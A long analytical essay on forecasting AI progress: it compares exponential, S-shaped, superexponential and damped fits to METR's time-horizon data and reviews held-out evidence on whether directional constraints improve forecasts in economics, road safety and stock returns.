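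Disagreement about the *level* of the horizon affects the dates less than the choice of curve does. Moss estimates that the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long for a task picked at random as for a task of average difficulty for its length. A statistician working with METR got much longer 80% horizons from a similar model, so the size of this gap is in dispute. Using the shorter horizon delays the 125-year date by 10 to 20 months, depending on the curve, while changing the curve can move it by more than two and a half years.

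### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest released in November 2025. Such a curve grows fastest at its midpoint, which they estimated had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

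On the data used to fit it, the S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This comparison is biased toward the S-curve because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimize the error in minutes, which depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. METR minimized the error in logarithms, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for horizons of two seconds and two hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they had no held-out test.

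Their second model explains why growth could look exponential and then stop:

horizon = a · (base capability) · (1 + c · reasoning capability)

Both capabilities follow S-curves, and a and c are constants. Base capability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its midpoint in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless developers find another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

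They also prove that in a simpler model, where capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints, capability grows exponentially at first, but its percentage growth rate falls as the components saturate one after another. The rate falls because the logarithm of an S-curve is concave. The simpler model therefore cannot produce the speed-up that Epoch AI found, but the fitted model can, because its "1 +" lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and then grow quickly.

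Later measurements fit neither curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and the best horizons in mid-2025 were about 90 to 110 minutes, so the first curve's ceiling is three to four hours. METR had already estimated about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and the lower end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours. METR's original doubling time of 207 days would give roughly eight hours for July 2026, when the second curve was supposed to flatten. Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours months earlier, and by November the best models could finish tasks of about a week.

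This rules out a plateau at those levels, but a higher one is still possible. On its time-horizon page, METR explains that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Suppose an exponential trend has reached 40 hours. An S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be at 38.5 hours, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours would be at 39.8. No measurement of time horizons is nearly precise enough to tell these curves apart. The case for a high plateau therefore has to rest on something other than the trend data, such as reasons to think the next breakthrough will be late.

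### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Growth is superexponential, or faster than exponential, when each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, the first doubling might take four months and each later one 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings | Months at a constant 4 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 40 |

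After six months, the accelerating horizon is only about 4% longer than the steady one. It would be very hard to tell them apart with a six-month test like Epoch AI's, even though the accelerating horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years.

The main advocates of such curves are the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They argue that if some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must be infinite, so the trend must reach infinity in finite time. A physicist among their readers objected that such curves are "unphysical" and that an exponential is usually the right default.

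Whether the argument works depends on how one defines the horizon. A 50% horizon can be infinite only if success stops falling below one half however long the task gets, and people don't manage that either. In METR's data, human success at 16 hours was about 22%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which the AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. If the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, for both the AI and people, the two lines cross at

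log t = (AI's intercept − human intercept) / (AI's slope − human slope)

where each slope is how fast success falls with length. As the AI's slope approaches the human one, the denominator goes to zero. Suppose the AI's intercept is 2 higher and the gap in slopes, per doubling of task length, shrinks steadily from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The crossing point goes from 16 minutes to 32 minutes, 1.7 hours, 17 hours and two years, and one more equal step makes it infinite. Steady progress in the underlying quantities is enough to produce a superexponential curve.

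On this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A statistical comparison that penalizes extra parameters gave the hyperbola 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon. For METR's own horizon, it gave the hyperbola 45% and the exponential 55%. The results depended on which models were included. METR also thinks its human testers were poorly motivated on long tasks, so the human baseline may be too low.

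The 50% horizon itself might also accelerate on some software tasks, because the AI can check its work and keep trying. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* points out that the AI can then usually recover from a bad decision, so success depends much less on task length. The post describes horizons on these tasks as already well into superexponential growth.

The early record of the *AI 2027* curve was poor. Its superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes that August (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A commenter there called this strong evidence against the model. But in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that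 could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have also reduced their reliance on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they say that disagreement about how superexponential the trend is can lead to "vastly different predictions", and that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. This avoids choosing a target horizon but still requires a curve, since they assume that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles at some rate.

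### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important new evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times and the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

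In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labor must speed up for AI progress to go twice as fast. Progress comes from both more compute and better methods, so if compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labor. If the two are equally important, labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because new ideas get harder to find, the required speedup keeps rising, and Cotra guesses that it is now about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

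If better AI speeds up researchers further, the pace could keep rising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, by METR's estimate, the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

METR's estimate compares two periods, though, which can show that the pace changed but not that it will change again. A jump followed by a steeper straight line can look much the same. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one than METR estimated.

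In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly treats the report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. A twofold speed-up without an obvious shortage of compute for experiments is evidence against such shortages limiting progress early, but they could still limit it later.

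Public measurements show less dramatic growth, with time horizons rising from about five hours in November 2025 to about 40 a year later. That is three doublings at four months each, close to the 4.3 months in Moss's linear model. An exponential at the 2025 pace fits this well, though METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. Its November update added tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these. AI also designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful.

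Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the extrapolations with work inside companies. The best 80% horizon on September 1, 2026, estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Most of this gap is a difference in level, which wouldn't matter much for the curve's shape, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. However, four months is a short period, some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead.

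These results agree with the WeirdML index. Acceleration is well documented for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models directly on the result. A forecaster should be much less willing to assume a convex curve for work that is hard to check.

### Damped trends

Forecasters outside AI often choose a compromise between a straight line and a plateau. A damped trend keeps the latest direction but reduces each further step by a constant factor φ, between 0 and 1:

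forecast after n steps = last level + (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ) · latest trend

In the example at the start of this section, the last level is 135 and the latest trend is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. With φ = 0.8, the forecast is 147 at 10²⁷ and 156.6 at 10²⁸, and it never exceeds 195. A damped trend is rising and concave by construction. With φ = 1, it becomes the straight line.

Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the damped trend in 1985, and it has done well in the M competitions, in which researchers forecast thousands of real series and compare the errors. In the fourth competition, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, the average percentage error was about 12.7% for a damped trend, 13.8% for a straight trend and 13.1% for a method with no trend. The straight trend did worse than no trend because recent growth often fades, and a line that continues it indefinitely can end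 up far off.

For AI, the effect of damping depends on the units. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. Without damping, it would reach about 41,000 hours in three years, or 20 years of full-time work. With φ = 0.8 per year, applied to the logarithm, it would reach about 3,600 hours, or less than two years of work. If the forecaster instead damps the horizon in hours, and it went from 20 to 40 hours over the last doubling, it would never pass 120 hours.

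The competition record may not apply to AI progress. The competitions mostly used business, economic and demographic series and forecast at most a few years ahead, usually much less. Damping also improved forecasts on average over a huge number of series, many of which had no lasting cause of growth. AI progress has had one, because companies have multiplied their spending on compute every year. AI that helps with research may now be another.

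Past technology trends only weakly support damping. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, costs fell slightly less than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years, but the undamped trend did well at shorter horizons. For AI, damping would recently have made forecasts worse. Extrapolating the 2025 pace without damping gives 38 hours for the end of 2026. Damping with φ = 0.8 per year lowers the forecast to about 25 hours, but the measured figure was already about 40 by November.

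Forecasts of an imminent slowdown have also been early so far. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's update at the start of 2026, predicted that the tenfold annual growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizable fraction of compute spending. This is plausible because a company can't keep multiplying the share of its compute that goes to one kind of training. But the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year in November, and the forecast has one year left to come true.

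For a forecast of six to twelve months, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of recent data is a sensible central forecast, since the accelerating and damped curves haven't yet moved far from it. For several years ahead, it's better to give each shape a weight and combine the results than to choose one. The weights need to be justified by something outside the series, such as the expected growth of compute or how easily a computer can check the work. If a plateau below a distant threshold gets any weight, there is no average date for reaching the threshold, because AI never reaches it on that curve. The forecaster should then report the median date and the probability that AI never reaches the threshold.

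## Whether the constraints improve accuracy on held-out data

Researchers have run held-out tests of assumed directions on product sales, road deaths and stock returns. More recently, several have refitted METR's task results under different constraints, but those comparisons are less clean tests of an assumed direction.

### Causal forces

*Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) is the closest test of the idea. It defines a causal force as the net direction in which everything acting on a series pushes it. Someone forecasting computer sales might think of rising incomes, better products and falling prices, and would only have to judge that together they push sales up, without measuring or forecasting each influence. The paper distinguishes five forces.

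| Force | Push if the series has been rising | Push if it has been falling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Unit sales |
| Decay | Down | Down | Production costs |
| Supporting | Up | Down | House prices, perhaps |
| Opposing | Down | Up | Inventories |
| Regressing | Toward an average | Toward an average | An athlete's results |

Growth and decay are directional priors because they fix a direction regardless of the series' past trend. Opposing forces act on inventories because managers cut them when storage gets expensive and rebuild them when customers have to wait. Supporting forces continue whatever trend exists, as ordinary extrapolation assumes. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) report in *Rule-Based Forecasting* that they had worked with hundreds of series and never found one with supporting forces.

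Armstrong and Collopy took 126 annual economic and demographic series from the 1982 M-Competition and held out the last six years of each. Each independently coded the force acting on every series, and one of them repeated the coding about three months later. They called a force unclear if their codes disagreed, the repeat coding differed, or either was unsure. They could not identify a force for 22 series. Of the other 104, the force was clear for 79 and unclear for 25.

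They then ran a forecasting program twice, once with the forces and once with every force marked as unknown. The program combines four simple forecasts. One repeats the last value (a random walk without drift), one extends a straight line fitted to the whole history, and two use exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight and extends the recent trend. The program weights these forecasts using 99 rules, 23 of which depend on the causal force. The table gives the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE).

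| Series | One year ahead, forces unknown | One year ahead, forces given | Six years ahead, forces unknown | Six years ahead, forces given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 with clear forces | 2.88 | 2.85 | 14.34 | 12.28 |
| 25 with unclear forces | 3.52 | 3.36 | 13.03 | 13.93 |
| All 104 | 2.98 | 2.85 | 14.26 | 12.53 |

When the force was clear, specifying it cut the error of six-year forecasts by 14% but made almost no difference to one-year forecasts. When the force was unclear, specifying it raised the six-year error by 7%, though the increase was not statistically significant. This supports discarding any direction on which the coders disagree.

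The program's other rules reduced error more than the forces did. A plain average of several extrapolations had a six-year error of 19.6 on the same series. The program's error was 14.26 without the forces, and adding them reduced it by another 1.7 points.

The forces helped the 79 clear series even though most of them were already moving as expected. Growth was the force in 92% of the series and the recent trend was upward in 96%, so at most nine can have had a recent trend that ran against the force. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than correcting the trend's direction, most likely from reduced damping. When the force is unknown, the program gives some weight to the last value and shrinks the trend as the horizon lengthens. When a series is rising and the force is growth, it does neither and extends the trend in full. Knowing the direction can thus improve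 a forecast by giving the forecaster a reason to trust the trend, even when its sign was already right.

The coding is a weak point. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy report 81% agreement between the coders and compare it with the number of available categories, which would suggest about 20% agreement by chance. But growth was the force in 68% of the series. If each coder chose growth that often, they would both have chosen it for 46% of the series by chance alone, so Cohen's kappa is at most about 0.65, which is decent but less impressive than 81% sounds.

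Hindsight is a bigger worry. The coders were the researchers testing the idea, and they judged the forces years after the series had ended. Someone who knows that an industry boomed will find it easy to see growth forces in its early sales, which could make the measured gain too large. Armstrong and Collopy point out that they used only general knowledge and that real specialists might have coded the forces better, which would make the measured gain too small. The study can't show which bias is larger.

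### Ignoring contrary trends

Armstrong and Collopy also tested a simpler rule that needs no special program. If an extrapolated trend contradicts the expected direction, the forecaster ignores it and predicts that the last value will persist. This is close to fitting a line whose slope cannot have the wrong sign, except that the flat forecast equals the last value instead of the average of past values.

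One example is a series of French inventories from the 1950s and 1960s. Inventories had been rising, and Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method, extended the rise. Because opposing forces act on inventories, the rule recommends a flat forecast. Over the six held-out years, the error of Holt's method was about 1.7 times that of the flat forecast.

Holt's trend agreed with the force in 84 of the 126 series and contradicted it in 20. On the 84 consistent series, Holt's method had about half the error of the flat forecast, so ignoring trends in general would have been a mistake. On the 20 contradictory series, the flat forecast reduced the MdAPE from 8.3 to 6.8 one year ahead and by 40% six years ahead, from 19.9 to 11.9.

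The six-year result depends on the error measure. Armstrong and Collopy also divided Holt's error by the flat forecast's error for each series and took the geometric mean of these ratios. The mean was 1.30 at one year, which favors the rule, and 0.90 at six years, which favors Holt. The two measures can disagree because the MdAPE takes the median of each method's errors separately, as three invented series show.

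| Series | Holt's error | Flat forecast's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 6% | 0.50 |
| B | 20% | 12% | 1.67 |
| C | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The median error is 20% for Holt and 12% for the flat forecast, but Holt is closer on two series out of three and the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.85. Both measures are legitimate, so the 40% figure is fragile when they favor different methods on only 20 series. At most nine of the 20 came from the group with clear forces, so at least 11 came from the group with unclear ones.

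Armstrong and Collopy ran a larger test of the rule on four more data sets. They moved the starting point forward one period at a time and compared the two methods wherever Holt's trend was contrary. The long forecasts were six years ahead for annual data and 18 quarters ahead for the Navy series.

| Data | Contrary forecasts, short / long | Holt's MdAPE, short / long | Flat forecast's MdAPE, short / long |
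|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sales of products | 60 / 32 | 9.3 / 28.1 | 7.6 / 18.0 |
| Economic and demographic series | 74 / 61 | 5.5 / 35.6 | 4.4 / 16.2 |
| US Navy personnel by pay grade | 688 / 535 | 4.0 / 20.1 | 3.2 / 12.8 |
| Epidemics in China | 121 / 95 | 27.7 / 133.0 | 25.0 / 71.8 |

The flat forecast was more accurate in all eight comparisons, but the two largest data sets hardly test a directional prior. For the Navy series, Armstrong and Collopy assumed opposing forces throughout and counted every forecast as contrary, so the rule amounted to never extrapolating. For the epidemics, they used turning points. They treated a series as contrary whenever its year-to-year change was smaller than the previous one, which happened at 74% of the starting points. A slowing epidemic is a sensible signal, but it comes from the data and isn't an assumption held in advance.

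That leaves the product sales and the economic series, with 134 short forecasts and 93 long ones. The rule cut the error by 18% and 20% one year ahead and by 36% and 54% six years ahead. These are large gains, and the only evidence here against the rule is the ratio of errors on the M-Competition series. There are fewer independent cases than forecasts, because six-year forecasts from neighbouring starting points share most of their outcomes.

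The gains are also much smaller when averaged over all forecasts, because contrary trends occurred in about 20% of the economic cases and the rule changes nothing in the rest. Armstrong and Collopy put the overall reduction in error at less than 4% one year ahead and almost 9% six years ahead. They compare this with averaging two extrapolation methods, which typically cuts error by about 7%.

Except for the epidemics, they kept each force constant over the forecast period. That is risky when someone can change the rules. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy give the example of mail sent by members of the US Congress, which had obvious growth forces as long as the public paid the postage. If members had been required to pay the postage themselves from 1976, the force would have changed to decay. A chart of the two forecasts shows them diverging widely.

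### Splitting a series that forces push both ways

Some series have no single direction to assume. Deaths on British roads depend on how much people drive, which was growing in the 1950s and 1960s, and on deaths per kilometre driven, which were falling as roads and cars got safer. Decomposition by causal forces splits the series into these two components, forecasts each one with its own direction, and multiplies the results:

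deaths = traffic volume × deaths per unit of traffic

Forecasting from 1967, this gave a more accurate ten-year forecast than extrapolating deaths directly.

Armstrong, Adya and Collopy recommend decomposition only when the components are as easy to forecast as the total, and they tested for this before each forecast. They made 225 forecasts of road deaths, injuries and accidents in Britain. In the 150 cases that passed the tests, decomposition cut the error by 16%. In the other 75 it raised the error by 42%. Decomposing in all 225 cases would have raised the error by about 3% on average.

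Multiplication explains why this can go so badly. If both component forecasts are 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. More generally, suppose the errors in the logarithms of the two components have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ. The error in the logarithm of the product then has variance

s₁² + s₂² + 2ρ·s₁·s₂

Decomposition helps only if the variance of its combined error is smaller than the variance of a direct forecast's error. If the component errors have standard deviations s₁ = 0.3 and s₂ = 0.4 and are independent, the combined standard deviation is 0.5. It rises to 0.61 if their correlation is 0.5 and falls to 0.36 if it is −0.5.

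The cost of having AI finish a frontier task has the same structure, since the price per token has been falling while the number of tokens per task has been rising. Splitting the cost lets a forecaster assume a direction for each component, even though they can't assume one for the total. But the errors in the two component forecasts may well be positively correlated. For instance, a chip shortage could keep the price per token high while new agents use more tokens than expected. The road forecasts also used nearly twenty years of annual data for each component, and no AI cost series is that long.

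### Sign restrictions on stock-return forecasts

Stock returns are a good test of directional priors because they are extremely noisy and theory often predicts the sign of a relationship. For example, returns should on average be higher after periods when dividends are high relative to share prices. Several researchers had concluded that regressions on such variables forecast no better than the average of past returns. In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) asked whether the regressions would forecast better if the forecaster rejected any slope with the wrong sign.

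They used 12 predictors of the return on the S&P 500 index in excess of the risk-free interest rate. For each one they fitted a regression on at least 20 years of data, forecast the next return, added the new observation and repeated the process up to 2005. The score compares the regression with the historical average:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (regression's squared error) / (historical average's squared error)

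A positive value means the regression did better. They tried two restrictions. One replaces the regression with the historical average whenever the slope has the wrong sign. The other replaces a negative forecast with zero, on the grounds that investors would not hold stocks if they expected to lose by doing so. The table shows some results for the slope restriction.

| Predictor | Monthly, unrestricted | Monthly, slope restricted | Annual, unrestricted | Annual, slope restricted |
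|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65% | 0.05% | 5.53% | 5.53% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 0.12% | 0.18% | 4.93% | 4.93% |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43% | −0.43% | −3.38% | −3.38% |
| Return on equity | −0.93% | −0.06% | −8.60% | −0.03% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52% | 0.51% | 5.54% | 5.54% |
| Default spread | −0.19% | −0.19% | −3.81% | −3.81% |

In the monthly data, restricting the slope improved six of the 12 predictors, made one very slightly worse and left five unchanged. In the annual data it changed only one, return on equity. According to the paper's text, the restrictions never made the results worse, but its table contains a few losses, all of 0.05 points or less.

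Where the restriction helped, it was often because the regression had been estimated on a short, unusual sample. In the early 1930s the earnings-price ratio was very high, which should predict good returns, but the regression up to that point had a negative slope. It therefore forecast that stocks would do worse than Treasury bills, and those forecasts did badly. The largest gain, for return on equity, is less interesting than it looks because it came mostly from replacing a useless predictor's slope with zero. Campbell and Thompson included that variable only because they needed it for another calculation, and nobody had claimed that it predicts the market by itself.

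Hindsight may have influenced the sign constraint too. The paper defines a wrong sign as one that differs from the "theoretically expected sign estimated over the full sample", which includes the years to be forecast. This hardly matters for a dividend ratio, because theory settles the sign, but it could matter for a variable whose expected direction is debatable.

Restricting the sign of the forecast helped more predictors than restricting the slope. In the monthly data, it helped nine of the 12, including the book-to-market ratio and the long-term bond yield, whose slopes had the expected sign but whose forecasts were sometimes implausibly low. The average monthly R² across the 12 rose from −0.18% to −0.04% with the slope restriction alone and to 0.19% with both restrictions.

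Campbell and Thompson also tried assuming the size of the slope as well as its sign. For ratios such as earnings to price, a simple theory of steady growth implies an intercept of zero and a slope of one, leaving nothing to estimate. This removes more noise than restricting only the sign, but it does more harm when the assumption is wrong. In monthly data, the fixed values beat the sign restrictions for every ratio, with R² between 0.24% and 0.97%. In annual data the results were mixed, and for the plain dividend-price ratio R² fell from 5.53% to 2.20%.

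Pettenuzzo, Timmermann and Valkanov (2013), in *Forecasting Stock Returns under Economic Constraints*, argue that replacing a negative return forecast with zero wastes information. The negative forecast shows that the regression's coefficients are wrong, but truncating it to zero leaves them unchanged, so the same mistake can recur the next month. Their Bayesian method requires the predicted return to be non-negative at every date in the sample, which means each new observation can rule out some combinations of intercept and slope. With the dividend yield as the predictor, truncation changed almost nothing before 1990, whereas the Bayesian constraint affected the forecasts much earlier.

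Across their predictors, the average out-of-sample R² rose from −0.53% to 0.19% for monthly returns, from −0.23% to 0.47% for quarterly ones and from −5.27% to 3.10% for annual ones. The constraint applies to the sign of the forecast, so these figures aren't evidence about restricting the signs of the slopes. An earlier version of the work, Valkanov (2008), restricted those too.

*Bagging Constrained Equity Premium Predictors* (Hillebrand, Lee and Medeiros, 2012) is the most direct re-test of the slope restriction. It uses Campbell and Thompson's monthly data with 11 of the predictors. Ten of the 11 restricted forecasts were at least as good as the unrestricted ones, but no restricted forecast from a single predictor beat the historical average by a statistically significant margin. For an investor choosing how much to hold in stocks, the restriction improved the outcome for only one predictor,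 again return on equity.

Hillebrand and colleagues also tried to smooth the restriction by bagging. They applied the sign rule to many resampled versions of the data and averaged the resulting forecasts, so that a slightly negative slope leads to a small positive one instead of zero. This beat the plain restriction for seven of the 11 predictors. Combining these weak predictors helped much more than restricting their signs, with or without bagging. The average of all 11 forecasts had an R² of 0.65% without any restriction, 0.67% with restricted slopes and 0.72% with bagging as well, and it beat the historical average significantly in all three cases.

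### Refitting METR's results

METR (2026) conceded in January that a spline constrained to fall as tasks get longer would be better than its logistic curves, in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. It gave four reasons for not having used one. The 80% horizon, which a constrained spline would improve most, had been an afterthought. METR also wanted a method that readers could easily understand, had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and already needed about 300,000 logistic fits to reproduce its results.

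With the straight line, better results can lower a model's estimated horizon, as METR demonstrated in March. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the estimated horizon. Pooled curves don't have this problem, because raising a measured success rate never lowers a pooled one.

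METR then compared about a dozen curves on held-out data. For each AI, it left out one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every family. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks in the same family can be nearly identical, so a curve could otherwise score well because it was fitted to a close copy of a task it is tested on.

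A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AIs did best on both squared error and log score (a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome). METR first pulled each AI's slope toward the average. Predictions kept improving as it pulled harder, so it ended up with a single slope. Several other curves were close behind, including a local regression that is free to rise. METR's list of close competitors leaves out both the isotonic fit and the monotone spline, which it had fitted to each AI separately, probably because such flexible curves need more data than one AI's results on about 230 tasks.

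For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public had a similar effect, cutting the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

Drew Nguyen and Fithian used METR's best curve, with the shared slope, as their baseline. They replaced its straight line with their monotone spline, whose shape all 26 AIs share. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four.

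The spline did better on all 12 measures, which combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. A more elaborate version, which lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, also did better on all 12. The measures overlap heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. For most individual AIs, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, because a straight line can't follow the flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. For some of these AIs, the new 50% horizon falls outside METR's original 95% interval. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, whose horizons are far beyond the flat stretch, so the refit changes the earlier part of the trend more than its current level.

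The straight line also assumes that success falls with task length, so this result doesn't show that directional priors help. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the assumption of a constant slope. Testing the direction would require comparing their spline with an otherwise identical one that is allowed to rise, and they did not publish that comparison. The closest substitute is METR's local regression, which is allowed to rise. It did about as well as the ordinary logistic curve, so there is no sign that ruling out a rise improved predictions.

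Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, found a clearer advantage for isotonic regression on 18 of the same AIs. With separate fits for each AI, isotonic regression had a Brier score of 0.1115, compared with 0.1212 for the logistic curve, an 8% improvement. Its log score was 2.1% better.

Whether the improvement is real depends on how Gulyas split the data, and the write-up specifies only five-fold cross-validation. If the split was by attempt, an AI's eight attempts at one task would usually be spread across the folds. Since 83% of such sets are all successes or all failures, the held-out results could largely be predicted from the attempts used for fitting. A flexible isotonic curve can benefit from this by fitting individual tasks, while a logistic curve with two parameters mostly cannot. Even a split by task could leak information between tasks from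 the same family.

METR's test prevented both kinds of leak, and isotonic fits were not among the best. The leak is therefore a plausible explanation for the difference, though METR also used somewhat different AIs and weights. Until someone repeats Gulyas's comparison with whole families left out, the 8% is best treated as an upper limit.

The choice of curve barely changes the estimated doubling time. Gulyas gets 121 days for the 50% horizon with logistic curves and 130 days with isotonic ones. The trend line fits the isotonic horizons less closely, accounting for 85% of their variation, compared with 92% for the logistic horizons.

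### Where the gains come from

The table lists the main results. For stock returns, the error is the regression's squared error divided by that of the historical average. The last column shows whether the comparison tests an assumed direction or something else.

| Test | Error without | Error with | Change | Tests an assumed direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forces, 79 clear series, six years | 14.34 | 12.28 | −14% | Yes, mostly through less damping |
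| Causal forces, 25 unclear series, six years | 13.03 | 13.93 | +7% | Yes |
| Contrary trends ignored, 20 M-Competition series, six years | 19.9 | 11.9 | −40% | Yes, but another measure disagrees |
| Contrary trends ignored, product sales, six years | 28.1 | 18.0 | −36% | Yes |
| Contrary trends ignored, economic series, six years | 35.6 | 16.2 | −54% | Yes |
| Contrary trends ignored, Chinese epidemics, six years | 133.0 | 71.8 | −46% | No, the direction came from the data |
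| Road deaths and accidents split, where tests advised it | | | −16% | Partly |
| Road deaths and accidents split, where tests advised against it | | | +42% | Partly |
| Slope sign, monthly stock returns, average of 12 predictors | 1.0018 | 1.0004 | −0.1% | Yes |
| Slope sign, annual stock returns, return on equity | 1.086 | 1.000 | −8% | Yes |
| Slope sign, annual stock returns, each of the other 11 | | | 0% | Yes |
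| Shared monotone spline, METR's data | | | Better on 12 of 12 measures | No, both curves must fall |
| Isotonic fit, METR's data | 0.1212 | 0.1115 | −8% | No, both curves fall, and the data split is unclear |

The gains range from nothing to more than half, depending mostly on how often the data contradicted the assumed direction. In the annual stock regressions, the data seem never to have contradicted it for 11 of the 12 predictors, and the results for those 11 are identical to two decimal places with and without the constraint. In Armstrong and Collopy's economic data, contradictions occurred about a fifth of the time, and the whole benefit of ignoring contrary trends comes from those cases.

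One can work out how much a sign constraint is worth. Let b be the true slope divided by the standard error of its estimate. If the constraint replaces negative estimates with zero, the expected squared error of the slope, relative to the unconstrained estimate, is

Φ(b) − b·φ(b) + b²·Φ(−b)

where Φ is the normal probability used earlier and φ is the height of the normal curve at b. Hillebrand and colleagues calculated the same quantity numerically.

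| True slope, in standard errors | Chance that the estimate is negative | Squared error, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 4.04 |
| −1 | 84% | 1.24 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

The constraint helps most when the true slope is close to zero, and it barely helps once the slope is two standard errors above zero. It reduces the error even when the assumed direction is slightly wrong, down to a true slope of about −0.84 standard errors. Below that, it increases the error, and the increase grows quickly. Assuming a direction is therefore most useful when the data are too weak to reveal it, which is also when it matters most that the assumption is right.

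How much a directional constraint affects a forecast's accuracy depends on how much of the error comes from the slope. Nearly all the error in a forecast of next month's stock return comes from news that no regression could predict, so even halving the slope's error changes the total by a fraction of a percent. The slope matters far more in a six-year extrapolation, where an error of 2 points a year grows to 12 points. This is why ignoring contrary trends cut errors by about twice as much or more at six years as at one.

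A sign constraint doesn't help with the best-known AI trends, because the data already make their direction clear. Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time of the time horizon implies a slope about ten standard errors above zero, so requiring it to be positive would change nothing. The tests in the table suggest that a forecaster can still use the direction to decide how far to damp such a trend, as Armstrong and Collopy's program did, but that is a judgement about the trend's strength, which the constraint doesn't inform.

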